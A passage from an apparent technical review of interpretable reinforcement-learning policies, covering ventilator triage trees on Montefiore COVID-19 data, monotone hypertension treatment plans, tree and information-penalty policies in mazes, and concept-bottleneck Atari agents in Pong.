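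### What the Montefiore records showed

The data came from 807 COVID-19 patients put on ventilators at Montefiore, a hospital system in New York City, between March and June 2020. The records include each patient's age, other personal characteristics, existing illnesses, and a SOFA score updated every two hours. At the peak, 253 patients were on ventilators at once. In total, 543 of the 807 died.

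The researchers then simulated what would have happened with fewer ventilators. They generated patients' hospital stays, applied a rationing rule, and counted the deaths. With 253 ventilators, no rationing is needed. The next table shows how many deaths each rule adds to the observed 543 when the hospital has only 180 ventilators, 29% fewer than it needed at the peak.

| Rule | Extra deaths with 180 ventilators |
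|---|---|
| First come, first served | 42.3 |
| Official New York rules | 39.9 |
| Small trees using only SOFA | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted policy from the MDP | 25.5 |

The official rules do hardly better than serving patients in order of arrival. Grand-Clément and colleagues attribute this to the Task Force having written them in 2015, before anyone knew how COVID-19 develops. The rules are therefore a weak benchmark, and beating them is partly evidence that triage rules should use data about the disease in question.

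The small trees avoid 22% of the extra deaths that occur under the official rules and 26% of those under first come, first served, which fits the researchers' summary of about 25%. This amounts to about nine fewer deaths than under the official rules, out of roughly 583. Most deaths in the simulation are not caused by rationing, so no triage rule could prevent them.

The unrestricted policy would avoid 5.6 more deaths than the small trees. This difference is the study's closest measure of what is lost by requiring an interpretable policy, but it is only an estimate. A better set of small trees may exist, which would make the loss smaller. The unrestricted policy may also not be the best one for the simulation, because it is optimal for an MDP that follows one patient, while patients in the simulation compete for ventilators. On these figures, the small trees achieve two thirds of the unrestricted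 policy's improvement over first come, first served.

### How the new rules differ

The researchers found it easier to identify patients who would not benefit from a ventilator at 48 or 120 hours than on arrival. They conclude that hospitals in a shortage should withdraw ventilators more readily at the reassessments, instead of turning more patients away at the start. The invented hospital had to turn more patients away at the start because its 48-hour rule didn't distinguish recovering patients from failing ones. In a real reassessment, staff can check the score again and see whether it is rising or falling, so they can use what they learn from a trial on the ventilator even if their rule is short.

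This advice may be hard to accept even if it is simple to follow. Taking a ventilator from a patient who is already using it is a different act from not offering one, but the simulation doesn't account for that difference because it counts only deaths.

The second difference is that the rules leave out age, other personal characteristics and existing illnesses. Grand-Clément and colleagues also computed trees that could use these features, and found that including them may bring no benefit over SOFA alone. They had an ethical reason to prefer SOFA alone, since the other features can further disadvantage groups who already face structural inequities. If the simpler rule saves as many lives, a hospital can avoid the dispute over age.

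Age may still carry useful information despite this result. A tree that is allowed to use age doesn't have to include it, so the best tree with access to age must be at least as good in the MDP as the best tree without it. If the larger set of features brings no gain, the extra features may add little to SOFA, the algorithm may have failed to find a better tree, or an improvement in the MDP may not have carried over to the simulation.

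### Testing the rules elsewhere

Nobody used these rules on patients. All 807 people in the data received a ventilator, so the simulation has to assume what would have happened to a patient who was refused one or had it taken away at 48 hours. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, another simulation of the official rules, also lacks outcome data. It calls for studies of how well patients survive when they receive a reallocated ventilator, and says that without them it remains unclear whether the New York rules would improve survival overall.

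The evidence for the new trees also comes from a single hospital system in a single wave of the pandemic. Because the best tree policy can depend on the mix of patients, a hospital with younger or less severely ill patients might need different trees, even if survival rates stayed the same. The researchers list tests on other groups of patients as future work, along with different reassessment times and rules that adapt to the number of free beds.

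Later studies have mostly tested other rules. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023) ran 10,000 simulations of the official rules and 10,000 of an improved version, using patients from one New York City health system. It noted that there was still little evidence on how the official rules would perform. *Simulating crisis triage* then compared both versions with a lottery and with first come, first served. There seems to be no published test of the Montefiore trees at another hospital.

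One later finding affects how to read the 25%. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared New York's score bands with a lottery, priority by age, and protocols that combine SOFA with existing illnesses, though it left out the reassessments. The same team's corrected figures, published later as *Correction*, show that the protocols differ most when there is about one bed for every two patients. With many more beds, almost everyone gets one under any rule, and with far fewer, almost nobody does. One rule's advantage over another at a given level of shortage is therefore a poor guide to its advantage at a different level.

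## Blood pressure treatment: plans that never reduce medication

Triage staff need short rules because they work under pressure. A doctor treating high blood pressure has more time and could look up a long plan on a computer, but may not follow it if its advice looks wrong. In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2024) found that the best unrestricted plan sometimes stops a patient's medication after a heart attack or stroke. They then looked for the best plan that never does this.

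They call such plans interpretable, meaning that the plans have a form doctors expect, not that they are "inherently explainable or transparent". A plan can list a different treatment for every condition and every year and still qualify, so the requirement limits the plan's form but not its size.

### The treatment model

The MDP covers ten years, with one decision a year. Each state combines a patient's health condition with facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. A living patient either has no history of heart attack or stroke, has a history of one or both, or has survived one this year. The actions are 196 combinations of up to five standard doses, drawn from five types of drug. Every plan, including the unrestricted optimum, must withhold treatment at very low blood pressure and provide it above 150/90.

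The model measures the return in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. Each drug subtracts about 0.002 QALYs a year for its side effects. At the end of the ten years, the model adds the QALYs the patient can still expect.

### Why the optimum can treat sicker patients less

The optimum tends to lower treatment as a patient's condition worsens. It seldom lowers treatment just because time has passed.

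Garcia and colleagues suggest that this happens because the plan maximises QALYs rather than minimising heart attacks and strokes. It treats patients intensively to prevent a first event. After that event, a drug's benefit is often smaller than the harm from its side effects.

The best plan can stop a drug after a heart attack, even though the model triples the odds of another one, because a drug's benefit depends on both how much it lowers the risk and how much the patient stands to lose. Suppose a drug lowers a healthy patient's risk of an event this year by 0.1 percentage points, and an event would take away 4 QALYs. The drug saves 0.004 QALYs and does 0.002 QALYs of harm, so it is worth taking. After a heart attack, the same drug lowers the risk by 0.3 points. If another event would take away only 0.5 QALYs, because the patient has already lost much of what a first event takes away, the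 drug saves 0.0015 QALYs. That is less than its harm, so the best plan stops it.

The model may overestimate this effect. It uses the same "history of heart attack" condition no matter how many heart attacks a patient has had, so it may underestimate the lasting damage from a second one.

### Monotone and class-ordered plans

To rule out such reductions, Garcia and colleagues rank the health conditions by severity and the treatments by how much they are expected to lower risk. Among single drugs, ACE inhibitors rank lowest, beta-blockers second highest and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) highest. A policy π is monotone if

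π(s) ≤ π(s′) whenever s ≤ s′

so a patient in a worse condition never gets a weaker treatment.

The differences between single drugs are small, so their ranking is debatable. A class-ordered monotone policy therefore applies the rule to classes of conditions, such as all those involving a stroke, and to classes of treatments, grouped by the number of drugs. A more severe class of conditions must never get a lower class of treatment, so the doctor may switch to a weaker drug but may not reduce the number of drugs.

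The table shows each plan's treatments in its last year for a 45-year-old who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and has normal cholesterol. Stage 1 hypertension means a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 130–139 or a diastolic pressure of 80–89, and stage 2 means anything above that.

| Blood pressure and plan | No history | After heart attack | After stroke | After both | Monotone? | Class-ordered? |
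|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, unrestricted optimum | ARB | none | none | none | no | no |
| Stage 1, best monotone and best class-ordered | ARB | ARB | ARB | ARB | yes | yes |
| Stage 2, unrestricted optimum and best class-ordered | beta-blocker | beta-blocker | ACE inhibitor | ACE inhibitor | no | yes |
| Stage 2, best monotone | beta-blocker | beta-blocker | beta-blocker | beta-blocker | yes | yes |

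At stage 1, the constraint changes the advice for every patient who has had a heart attack or stroke from no drug to one ARB. This patient loses less than 0.0001 QALYs as a result, or under an hour of healthy life. At stage 2, the optimal plan only switches to a weaker drug, so it already meets the class-ordered rule.

### Finding the best ordered plan

Earlier researchers mostly looked for conditions under which the unrestricted optimum is monotone anyway. Those conditions often fail in practice, so Garcia and colleagues impose the order with a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In the form they solve, it works like OMDT, with yes-or-no variables x(s, a) that are 1 if the plan gives treatment a in condition s. In place of OMDT's tree constraints, it has

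x(s, a) ≤ Σ x(s + 1, a′), summed over all treatments a′ at least as strong as a

where s + 1 is the next more severe condition. If the plan gives a in condition s, the left side is 1, so the plan must give something at least as strong in condition s + 1. The class-ordered version does the same with classes.

With six health conditions for living patients and 196 treatments, there are about 85 billion monotone plans for a single year, so trying them all is impractical. But if the number of conditions stays fixed, the number of plans grows only polynomially with the number of treatments. In theory, that makes finding the best monotone plan easier than finding the best tree.

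Clinicians rarely reduce blood pressure medication, so a further constraint prevents treatment from getting weaker from one year to the next. As printed, it requires the treatment for each condition next year to be at least as strong as the treatment for every condition this year. If stroke survivors get two drugs this year, patients with no history must get at least as strong a treatment next year, even though nobody moves from the first group to the second. This favours giving everyone the same treatment, and the best plan under this constraint usually does so within each year.

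Garcia and colleagues define the price of interpretability in the usual way, as the optimal plan's return minus the best permitted plan's return, both measured from the same distribution of starting states. They prove that this price is never higher for class-ordered plans than for monotone plans if the classes follow the same ranking, because every monotone plan then also meets the class-ordered rule.

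### What the order costs

The data came from a national health survey and covered 4,590 white and African American adults aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke, who represent 66.5 million people. The researchers computed separate plans for each person and compared them with the 2017 US clinical guidelines. The table gives QALYs per 100,000 patients.

| Blood pressure | Optimum's gain over guidelines | Best monotone plan's gain | Monotone price | Class-ordered price |
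|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 5,603 | 5,569 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Stage 1 | 7,392 | 7,373 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| Stage 2 | 2,451 | 2,422 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| Everyone, including normal | 3,262 | 3,246 | 15.6 | 15.4 |

The monotone plans give each person about 12 more days of healthy life than the guidelines do, and about 80 minutes less than the optimal plan. The class-ordered plans recover less than a minute of that loss. Garcia and colleagues write that the loss generally increases with blood pressure, but in these averages it is largest for people whose blood pressure is only elevated.

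The gain over the guidelines calls for more caution than the loss from never reducing medication. The guidelines leave many people with elevated pressure or stage 1 hypertension untreated, while the computed plans often give them at least one drug. Whether that helps as much as the table suggests depends on the model's estimates of benefits and side effects. The researchers also tested the plans in the same model they had used to optimise them, so the guidelines could not have beaten the optimal plan.

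The loss from requiring a monotone plan is small partly because everyone starts with no history of heart attack or stroke, and most people of this age go ten years without either. In the invented example, a monotone plan that gives everyone the drug loses nothing on healthy patients and 0.0005 QALYs a year on each patient who has had a heart attack. The loss grows with the share of patients who have had one. Once they make up more than 80% of the group, the best monotone plan for that year gives nobody the drug, and healthy patients lose its benefit.

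### Changing the order and the starting point

Garcia and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of an ordered plan and other starting distributions. The losses from requiring an ordered plan are again in QALYs per 100,000 patients.

| Change | Class-ordered price | Monotone price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Reverse the ranking of conditions | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Put all conditions after a heart attack or stroke in one class | 18.3 | 18.3 |
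| Group treatments by effect on systolic pressure | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Rank and group treatments by effect on diastolic pressure | 19.6 | 71.5 |
| Start 99% of the weight in healthy states in the first year | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| Spread 99% of the weight over all states in the first year | 92.0 | 98.3 |
| Spread the weight evenly over all states and years | 121.4 | 129.1 |

The loss in the scenario with no changes differs from the earlier figure because this comparison leaves out 13 million people, about a fifth of the population, for whom the solver exceeded its one-hour limit in at least one scenario.

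Reversing the ranking of conditions, so that sicker patients can never get more treatment than healthier ones, barely changes how much is lost by requiring an explainable policy. The loss might be expected to almost disappear, because the optimal policy often follows that pattern. The likely reason it doesn't is the constraint on treatment over time. If that constraint stayed in place, a drug given to healthy patients one year still had to continue for stroke survivors the next, whichever way the conditions were ranked. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the ranking doesn't matter.

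Ranking treatments by diastolic pressure nearly quadruples the loss from requiring monotone plans. The model calculates risk from systolic pressure alone, so a higher-ranked drug may do less to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The loss from requiring class-ordered plans rises much less, because their broader treatment groups leave more freedom to choose a useful drug.

The starting distribution has the largest effect on how much healthy life is lost by requiring plans that never reduce medication. Garcia and colleagues call their plans robust to changes in this distribution, and even the largest loss in the table is only about 11 hours per person. But that is seven times the loss under the original distribution, and a clinic that mostly sees people after a heart attack or stroke should not rely on the lower figure.

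### Learning an ordered plan from simulated patients

The mixed-integer programme needs every transition probability. Marrero and Yi (2024), in *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension*, instead learn from simulated patients, whose risks they estimate from survey data and medical studies. They use 21 treatments that differ only in the number and size of doses.

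The method simulates a patient over ten years 100,000 times and estimates the value Q of each treatment in each condition and year. While learning, it tries only treatments that fit the order, given what it last tried in milder and more severe conditions. It then chooses the monotone plan with the highest total Q over all conditions and years.

For the patient with stage 2 hypertension, the unrestricted optimum starts with three half doses and reduces treatment as health worsens. The best monotone plan keeps the three half doses throughout. The learned plan starts with two half doses and moves up to two full doses. It loses up to 0.007 QALYs, or about two and a half days of healthy life, compared with the optimum. Marrero and Yi consider this loss too small to matter in practice. The loss is still much larger than the 80 minutes in the population study, though the two models differ.

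The paper also claims that the method converges to the best monotone plan as the number of simulated patients grows. The proof shows that the method considers the right set of plans, but not that it picks the best one. The final step weights every condition equally, while the best monotone plan depends on which condition patients start in. In the invented example, if the patient has already had a heart attack, the best monotone plan for that year is to give no drug. Weighting the values equally gives 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015 for treating patients in both conditions and 0 for treating them in neither, so the method would prescribe the drug. The Q values also assume that later treatment follows the unrestricted optimal plan, which a monotone plan may not allow.

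### When the surprising advice is right

A serious objection to ordered plans is that they may rule out the most useful thing an optimiser can find, a treatment that doctors would not have thought of. If the model is right about the patient with stage 1 hypertension, the ordered plan gives stroke survivors a drug that does them more harm than good. An average loss of 80 minutes can hide this harm, because much of the loss may fall on the few people who have had a heart attack or stroke. The same objection applies to the constraint on treatment over time. Clinicians rarely reduce medication now, but that doesn't show that reducing it would be a mistake.

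But the surprising advice may also be wrong, because it depends on the estimated harm from each drug, how the model treats repeated events, and the choice to maximise QALYs. Garcia and colleagues note that a plan designed to minimise heart attacks and strokes might instead prescribe the highest dose allowed. Medical knowledge can also catch errors that the data don't reveal. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes earlier work in which people reviewed medical rules found by machine learning. Their changes improved predictions on a separate sample, though not on the original test set.

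The price of interpretability is calculated as if the model were correct, so it can't show which plan is actually better for patients. If the model is wrong about stroke survivors and the doctors are right, the ordered plan could be better for patients than the plan that is optimal under the model. If a designer imposes the order from the start, nobody examines this disagreement. The designer could instead compute both plans and ask doctors to review the cases where the plans differ.

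Garcia and colleagues argue for monotone plans mainly because doctors are more likely to accept them, and a plan helps patients only if doctors follow it. On their figures, even a small difference in acceptance would make the monotone plans the better choice, because they keep 99.5% of the optimal plans' gain over the guidelines. If 1,000 doctors would follow the monotone plans, at least 996 would have to follow the optimal plans for those to do more good.

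The researchers did not test whether doctors accept monotone plans more often, though one of them is a practising physician and others advised on the model. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports a small usability study in which physicians unanimously rejected a display of simple rules and warned of "false security". However, those rules only approximated a more complex model, whereas a monotone plan is the actual policy.

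## Mazes: one measure of complexity costs nothing, another changes the route

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* proves that, for one class of mazes, requiring the policy to be a decision tree does not reduce performance. The proof measures complexity by the depth of the tree and allows the depth to grow slowly with the number of obstacles. Other researchers measure complexity by how much information a policy takes from its surroundings. In their mazes, penalizing the use of information can send the agent along a different route.

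### Shortest paths that turn at corners

The theorem covers mazes on an infinite grid in d dimensions, with k obstacles. Each obstacle is a rectangular box aligned with the grid. The agent knows its coordinates, moves one square at a time along one axis, and receives a penalty of 1 for every move until it reaches a fixed goal. A move always succeeds unless an obstacle blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is.

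Under these assumptions, some policy that takes a shortest path from every square is a tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), meaning at most a constant times (log k + 2^d). The tree's tests are linear, so a test can compare a sum of coordinates with a threshold, as in "is x + y at most 10?"

The map below has two obstacles, marked #. G is the goal and S is a possible start.

```
 x      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
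y =  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
y =  0  G  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  S
y = -1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
y = -2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
y = -3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
y = -4  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
y = -5  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
y = -6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The proof uses lines along each side of each obstacle and through the goal, extended across the board. An obstacle's sides run through the free squares next to it, so here the vertical lines are at x = 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the horizontal ones are at y = −6, −3, −1, 0 and 1. They cross at 20 points, called corners in the proof. No obstacle begins or ends between neighbouring lines, so each region between them is completely free or blocked.

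Inside a free region, the agent's moves, such as three left and two up, lead to the same square in any order. A shortest path can therefore be rerouted through corners without getting longer. The argument works backwards from the goal to the last point where the path reached a new line. From that point, the goal and a suitable corner lie in the same free region, and going through the corner adds no moves. The argument then repeats with that corner in place of the goal.

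An endless board therefore reduces to a small network of corners, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the distance from each corner to the goal. One shortest route from S goes left until x = 6, up until y = 1, left until x = 0, and down to the goal, taking ten moves.

The tree first finds the agent's region by halving the list of vertical lines with each test, then doing the same with the horizontal lines. The log k comes from this halving. A region in two dimensions has at most four corners, so at most three more tests decide which one gives the shortest total distance. The agent can repeat a move until it reaches the next line, instead of going through the whole tree before every move. Finding the next instruction then takes a fixed number of steps, however many obstacles there are.

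### What the depth leaves out

A shallow tree can still be very large. With 100 obstacles, there may be 201 lines in each direction, dividing the board into about 160,000 regions, counting lines and corners as regions. A patient person could follow the 20 or so tests needed to choose a move, but reading the whole policy might mean going through tens of thousands of branches. The theorem doesn't guarantee the smallest possible tree, so a particular maze may have a smaller one.

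Linear tests also do more work than they seem to. Imagine an empty square room whose coordinates run from 0 to 100, with doors at (0, 0) and (100, 100) and a goal outside that is equally far from both doors. An agent should use the first door if x + y is below 100 and the second if it is above. A tree can do this with three tests:

- Is x + y at most 100?
- If yes, is x above 0? Go left if so, otherwise down.
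- If no, is x below 100? Go right if so, otherwise up.

A tree whose tests each use only one coordinate can represent the diagonal boundary only as a series of steps. Each leaf can cover at most two of the 100 squares just below the diagonal, and at most two of the 100 just above it, without sending some agent to the wrong door. An optimal tree therefore needs at least 100 leaves, or 99 tests. It would need more in a wider room with the same number of obstacles.

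Replacing the first test with "is x at most 50?" gives a simpler rule with the same number of tests. Agents then need about 75 moves on average to reach a door, compared with 67 under the optimal rule. Requiring a three-test tree therefore lengthens the average route in this room only if the tests may not combine coordinates. People may find "is x + y at most 100?" easy enough, but a test on a weighted sum of ten medical measurements would be harder to check by hand.

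The number of dimensions also matters, because a region in d dimensions can have 2^d corners and the tree may have to compare all of them, which means 1,024 when d is 10. In the proof, finding the region takes about d log k tests, so the plain log k in the formula holds only when d is fixed. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* suggests that doses of several drugs could form such a maze, with a maximum dose acting as an obstacle. If a patient starts with only n of the doses above zero, 2^n replaces 2^d in the bound. For a patient who starts on two of ten drugs, the tree would have to compare only four corners.

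The theorem allows only one kind of randomness, in which every move has the same probability of failing and leaving the agent where it is. This makes every route longer by the same factor, so the shortest route stays the shortest. The theorem doesn't cover sideways slips, which make some routes slower or more dangerous than others. Such slips occur in Frozen Lake and in the maze from Andriushchenko and colleagues, where the best tree of depth two fell slightly short of the optimum, so neither result contradicts the theorem. The theorem also allows the tree's depth to grow with the number of obstacles, so a fixed limit of two or three tests could lower performance even in a maze without slips.

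### Counting the bits in a policy

Another measure of complexity is how much the agent's action depends on its state. An agent that always goes right doesn't need its location to choose an action, but one that must turn at a particular square does.

Policies may now be random, so π(a | s) stands for the probability of taking action a in state s. Let p(s) be the share of decisions that the agent makes in state s, and let ρ(a) be the share of all its decisions in which it takes action a. The mutual information between state and action is

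I(S; A) = Σ p(s) π(a | s) log₂ [ π(a | s) / ρ(a) ], summed over all states and actions.

The result is in bits per decision. It is zero if the action probabilities are the same in every state. If the state fully determines the move and the agent uses four moves equally often, it is 2 bits.

The formula also works with a default policy ρ fixed in advance, such as "pick each move equally often". The sum is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the default, averaged over states. This is never smaller than the mutual information, and equals it when the default matches the agent's average mix of actions.

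With a price of λ per bit, the objective is to maximise

J(π) − λ · E[ Σ log₂ ( π(aₜ | sₜ) / ρ(aₜ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, with the same discounting as the rewards. The agent pays for information every time it uses it, not once for each test written in a tree.

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, derived a Bellman equation for problems of this kind. Their count of information also includes a term for how the environment responds to each action. Without that term, and with a fixed default ρ, the equation becomes

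V(s) = λ log₂ Σₐ ρ(a) · 2^( Q(s, a) / λ ), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E V(s′),

and the best policy is

π(a | s) = ρ(a) · 2^( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ).

Where the ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest Q, this one takes a "soft" maximum, which approaches the largest Q as λ falls to zero and the default policy's average Q as λ grows. For any positive λ, the policy is random unless the default allows only one action. If the default treats two actions alike, the odds of choosing the better one double for every λ by which its Q exceeds the other's. If their Q values are 9 and 8, the agent picks the better action two times in three with a penalty of 1 per bit, and about 999 times in 1,000 with a penalty of 0.1. The agent therefore uses its bits where a mistake would greatly reduce its return, and acts almost at random where the choice matters little.

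When the default ρ is fixed, action probabilities can again be chosen separately for each state, which was impossible for states that share a leaf of a tree. The best policy also doesn't depend on the starting point. Neither is true when ρ has to match the agent's own average, because changing the policy in one state then changes the penalty on actions in all the others.

Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by repeatedly computing the average mix of actions under the current policy, then finding the best policy with that mix as the default. They prove that this process converges, but not necessarily to the best policy, because the problem can have several local optima.

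### The price at which the traveller changes roads

From junction A, the traveller can take the short road (left, right, left) for a return of 7, or the long road (right five times) for a return of 5. Suppose the default is the same at every junction and is the traveller's own average mix of turns.

On the short road two turns in three are left. Each left turn then costs log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits and the right turn costs log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, or 2.75 bits in all. On the long road every turn is the same, so the journey uses no bits. The short road scores 7 − 2.75λ and the long road scores 5, so the best route changes at

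λ = 2 / 2.75 ≈ 0.73 per bit.

Allowing random turns barely moves this point, because a wrong turn usually ends in a pit.

A tree with the single test "is there a signpost?" can also follow the short road, so the traveller loses nothing under a depth limit of one. With a penalty of 1 per bit, however, the short road scores 4.25 and the long road becomes the better choice.

The answer also depends heavily on the default:

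| Default policy | Bits, short road | Bits, long road | When the long road is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's own average mix | 2.75 | 0 | above 0.73 per bit |
| Right 90% of the time | 6.80 | 0.76 | above 0.33 per bit |
| Left and right equally often | 3 | 5 | never |
| Own average mix, given the last turn | 0 | 0 | never |

With an even default, every deliberate turn adds one bit, even if it repeats the previous one. The long road needs more turns and therefore more bits, so raising the penalty per bit never makes it the better road. At a very high penalty, the traveller flips a coin at each junction and usually ends in a pit. A designer who wants to favour repeated actions has to choose a default under which they need fewer bits.

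In the last row, the default can depend on the previous turn. Turns on the short road alternate, so the previous turn predicts the next one perfectly and the traveller incurs no complexity penalty.

### Route changes in larger mazes

Tanaka and colleagues tested a similar choice in a maze. Alice walks through it without knowing its layout. Bob knows the layout and tells her to go north, east, south or west, or to rest, but he is penalized for getting information about where she is. If the way is clear, an instruction normally works with a probability of at least 0.8, but Alice may instead drift in any open direction or stay put. Each step before she reaches the goal adds a penalty of 1, and missing the deadline adds 10,000.

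One path to the goal is short but passes several dead-end alleys, so Bob has to know Alice's position fairly exactly. The other is longer and needs only rough directions. With a deadline of 55 steps and an information price of 1, Bob's policy sends Alice along the short path. At a price of 10 it mostly sends her along the long one, and uses less information in total. (The calculation uses natural logarithms, so these prices correspond to about 0.7 and 7 per bit.)

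The route depends on more than the complexity penalty. With the penalty still at 10, bringing the deadline forward to 45 steps changed the solution again. Letting Bob's instruction, and the penalty for it, depend on the previous instruction also changed the solution, bringing back the short path as it did for the traveller. The method can stop at a local optimum, so these four solutions may not be the best possible, but they follow the expected pattern in a maze built to offer this choice.

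Tishby and Polani varied the penalty on information across its whole range in a simpler maze, with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite one, and a penalty of 1 per step. When the information penalty is very high, the agent wanders almost at random. It still reaches the goal eventually, because a wrong move in this maze only wastes time. As the information penalty falls, the policy becomes more precise and the route gets shorter. When the information penalty is close to zero, the agent takes a shortest route, and among equally short routes it chooses one that needs the least information.

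### Drivers that keep their distance

Tables of probabilities are impractical when the agent sees a camera image or dozens of sensor readings. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, put a price on information for neural networks. One network turns each observation into a short internal code, a second predicts the next code from the current code and action, and a third chooses the action from the code. The agent receives the adjusted reward

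r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ [ log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) ]

where z is the code, φ gives the probability of each code after looking, and m gives its probability according to the prediction made before looking. If the prediction was good, the two terms nearly cancel and the observation costs almost nothing. The agent can therefore save bits by learning to predict better, but also by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

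That second option changes how an agent drives in a simulated road task. The agent earns more by going faster without hitting anyone, and it can overtake by using the lane for oncoming traffic. It passed fewer cars as Eysenbach and colleagues reduced the number of bits it could use. In another version, where it had to stay in its lane, the limited agent left a longer gap to the car in front. It uses more information when another car is within 15 metres, and it avoids this by keeping more than 30 metres away.

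These drivers give up some speed for a strategy that requires less attention. The researchers say the method's main limitation is lower reward on the training task, but policies that used fewer bits handled some disturbances better. On a simulated four-legged robot, small adversarial changes to the physics flipped over agents that used 3 bits or more, while those using fewer stayed upright. Agents using fewer bits also did better when the robot became heavier or the ground more slippery.

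The return a policy earns under a given bit limit depends on the method as well as the task. On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, the new method earned 3,562. A recurrent network, which also carries information forward from earlier observations, earned 1,978, and methods that compress each observation separately earned about 530. Poor search may therefore explain a low return under an information limit, just as it may explain a low return from a small tree.

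### Few bits can still be hard to read

Eysenbach and colleagues call behaviour simple if it is predictable. A car that stays in its lane and keeps a long gap is probably easier for other drivers to anticipate. But in their method, neural networks both make the predictions and drive the car. At 0.3 bits, a policy for a running robot used only 2 of the 50 numbers in its internal code. Using so few numbers does not by itself make the policy readable, because what they mean depends on the network that computes them.

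An invented example shows the difference between the two ideas more clearly. An agent in a corridor of 1,000 squares can go left or right, and it visits every square equally often. Under one rule, it goes left in the first 500 squares and right in the rest. Under the other, it goes left with probability 0.6 in 500 squares chosen with no pattern, and with probability 0.4 in the others.

| Rule | Bits per decision | Tests needed to write it as a tree |
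|---|---|---|
| Left in the first half, right in the second | 1 | 1 |
| 60% left in scattered squares, 40% left elsewhere | 0.03 | about 500 |

The first rule is easy to remember, even though it uses as much information as any rule with two actions can. The second uses about a thirty-fifth as much, but nobody could remember it. (Its tree would need a probability in each leaf instead of a fixed action.) Renumbering the squares at random would leave both bit counts unchanged, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether squares that share an action are next to each other, but a tree does.

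A penalty per bit does not favour neat patterns. The soft-maximum formula assigns separate probabilities to each state, and two neighbouring squares get the same ones only if the Q values of their actions differ by the same amounts. Bob's policy in the maze has five probabilities for every square at each of 55 steps, which would make a long table even on the route where he needs little information.

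Even a tiny penalty on complexity makes the agent choose at random between equally good moves. In the four-square grid, with all four moves equally likely by default, the agent would choose right or down with equal probability in the top left square, and any of the four moves at the goal. It would earn as much as the one-test tree but be harder to predict.

Counting bits also leaves out the effort of memorising a plan. If the default can change between steps and every move goes as intended, an agent can follow a fixed list of 1,000 turns without using any information about its position, so the list counts as zero bits however irregular it is. Tanaka and colleagues' measure has this property, and Bob needs more than zero bits only because Alice sometimes drifts off course.

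A penalty per bit may still help find a strategy that is easy to write down. When the penalty is above 0.73 per bit, the traveller's policy is "always right", which needs no test. In the larger maze, a designer could take the long path preferred under a high penalty, drop the probabilities, and search for a small tree that follows it. Tanaka and colleagues didn't try this, and the tree would have to be evaluated separately, because a path that needs little information on average may still have one or two places where the agent has to turn.

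## Pong: an agent that may use only named objects and relations

A policy can be short, or use few bits, and still depend on something its designers never intended. Another way to limit a policy is to restrict what it may refer to. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play nine Atari games using only named objects, such as "ball", and named relations, such as "vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle".

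Their clearest result comes from Pong. The agent moves a paddle up and down on one side of the screen, and the game controls the opponent's paddle on the other. Whoever gets the ball past the other paddle wins a point, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

### From the screen to a tree

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents". A concept bottleneck forces a model to translate its input into named concepts and to decide using only those. SCoBots do this in stages:

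1. An object detector ω turns the latest frames s into a list of objects. Each has a class, a size, a colour, an orientation, and a position in the current and previous frames.
2. Functions μ, which people write in advance, compute relations from this list, such as distances along each axis, speeds and velocities.
3. A small neural network learns by policy gradients to choose actions from these concepts, over 20 million frames.
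4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree ρ.

The finished policy is π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))). It must choose the same action in any two states that produce the same concepts, just as a tree must for states in the same leaf. This constraint doesn't limit the tree's depth, and the researchers leave shallower trees to future work.

An expert can narrow the vocabulary further by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions before training. In these experiments, the researchers acted as the expert.

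### Why watching the opponent works

The researchers traced the tree's decisions in Pong and found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent largely ignored the ball and moved its paddle to match the opponent's height.

This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

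Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's side at height 60 and reaches the agent's side at height 150. The opponent keeps following the ball after hitting it, so its paddle also ends up near 150. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so a few pixels of error don't matter. "Go to the ball's height" and "go to the opponent's height" therefore both return the ball and earn the same reward.

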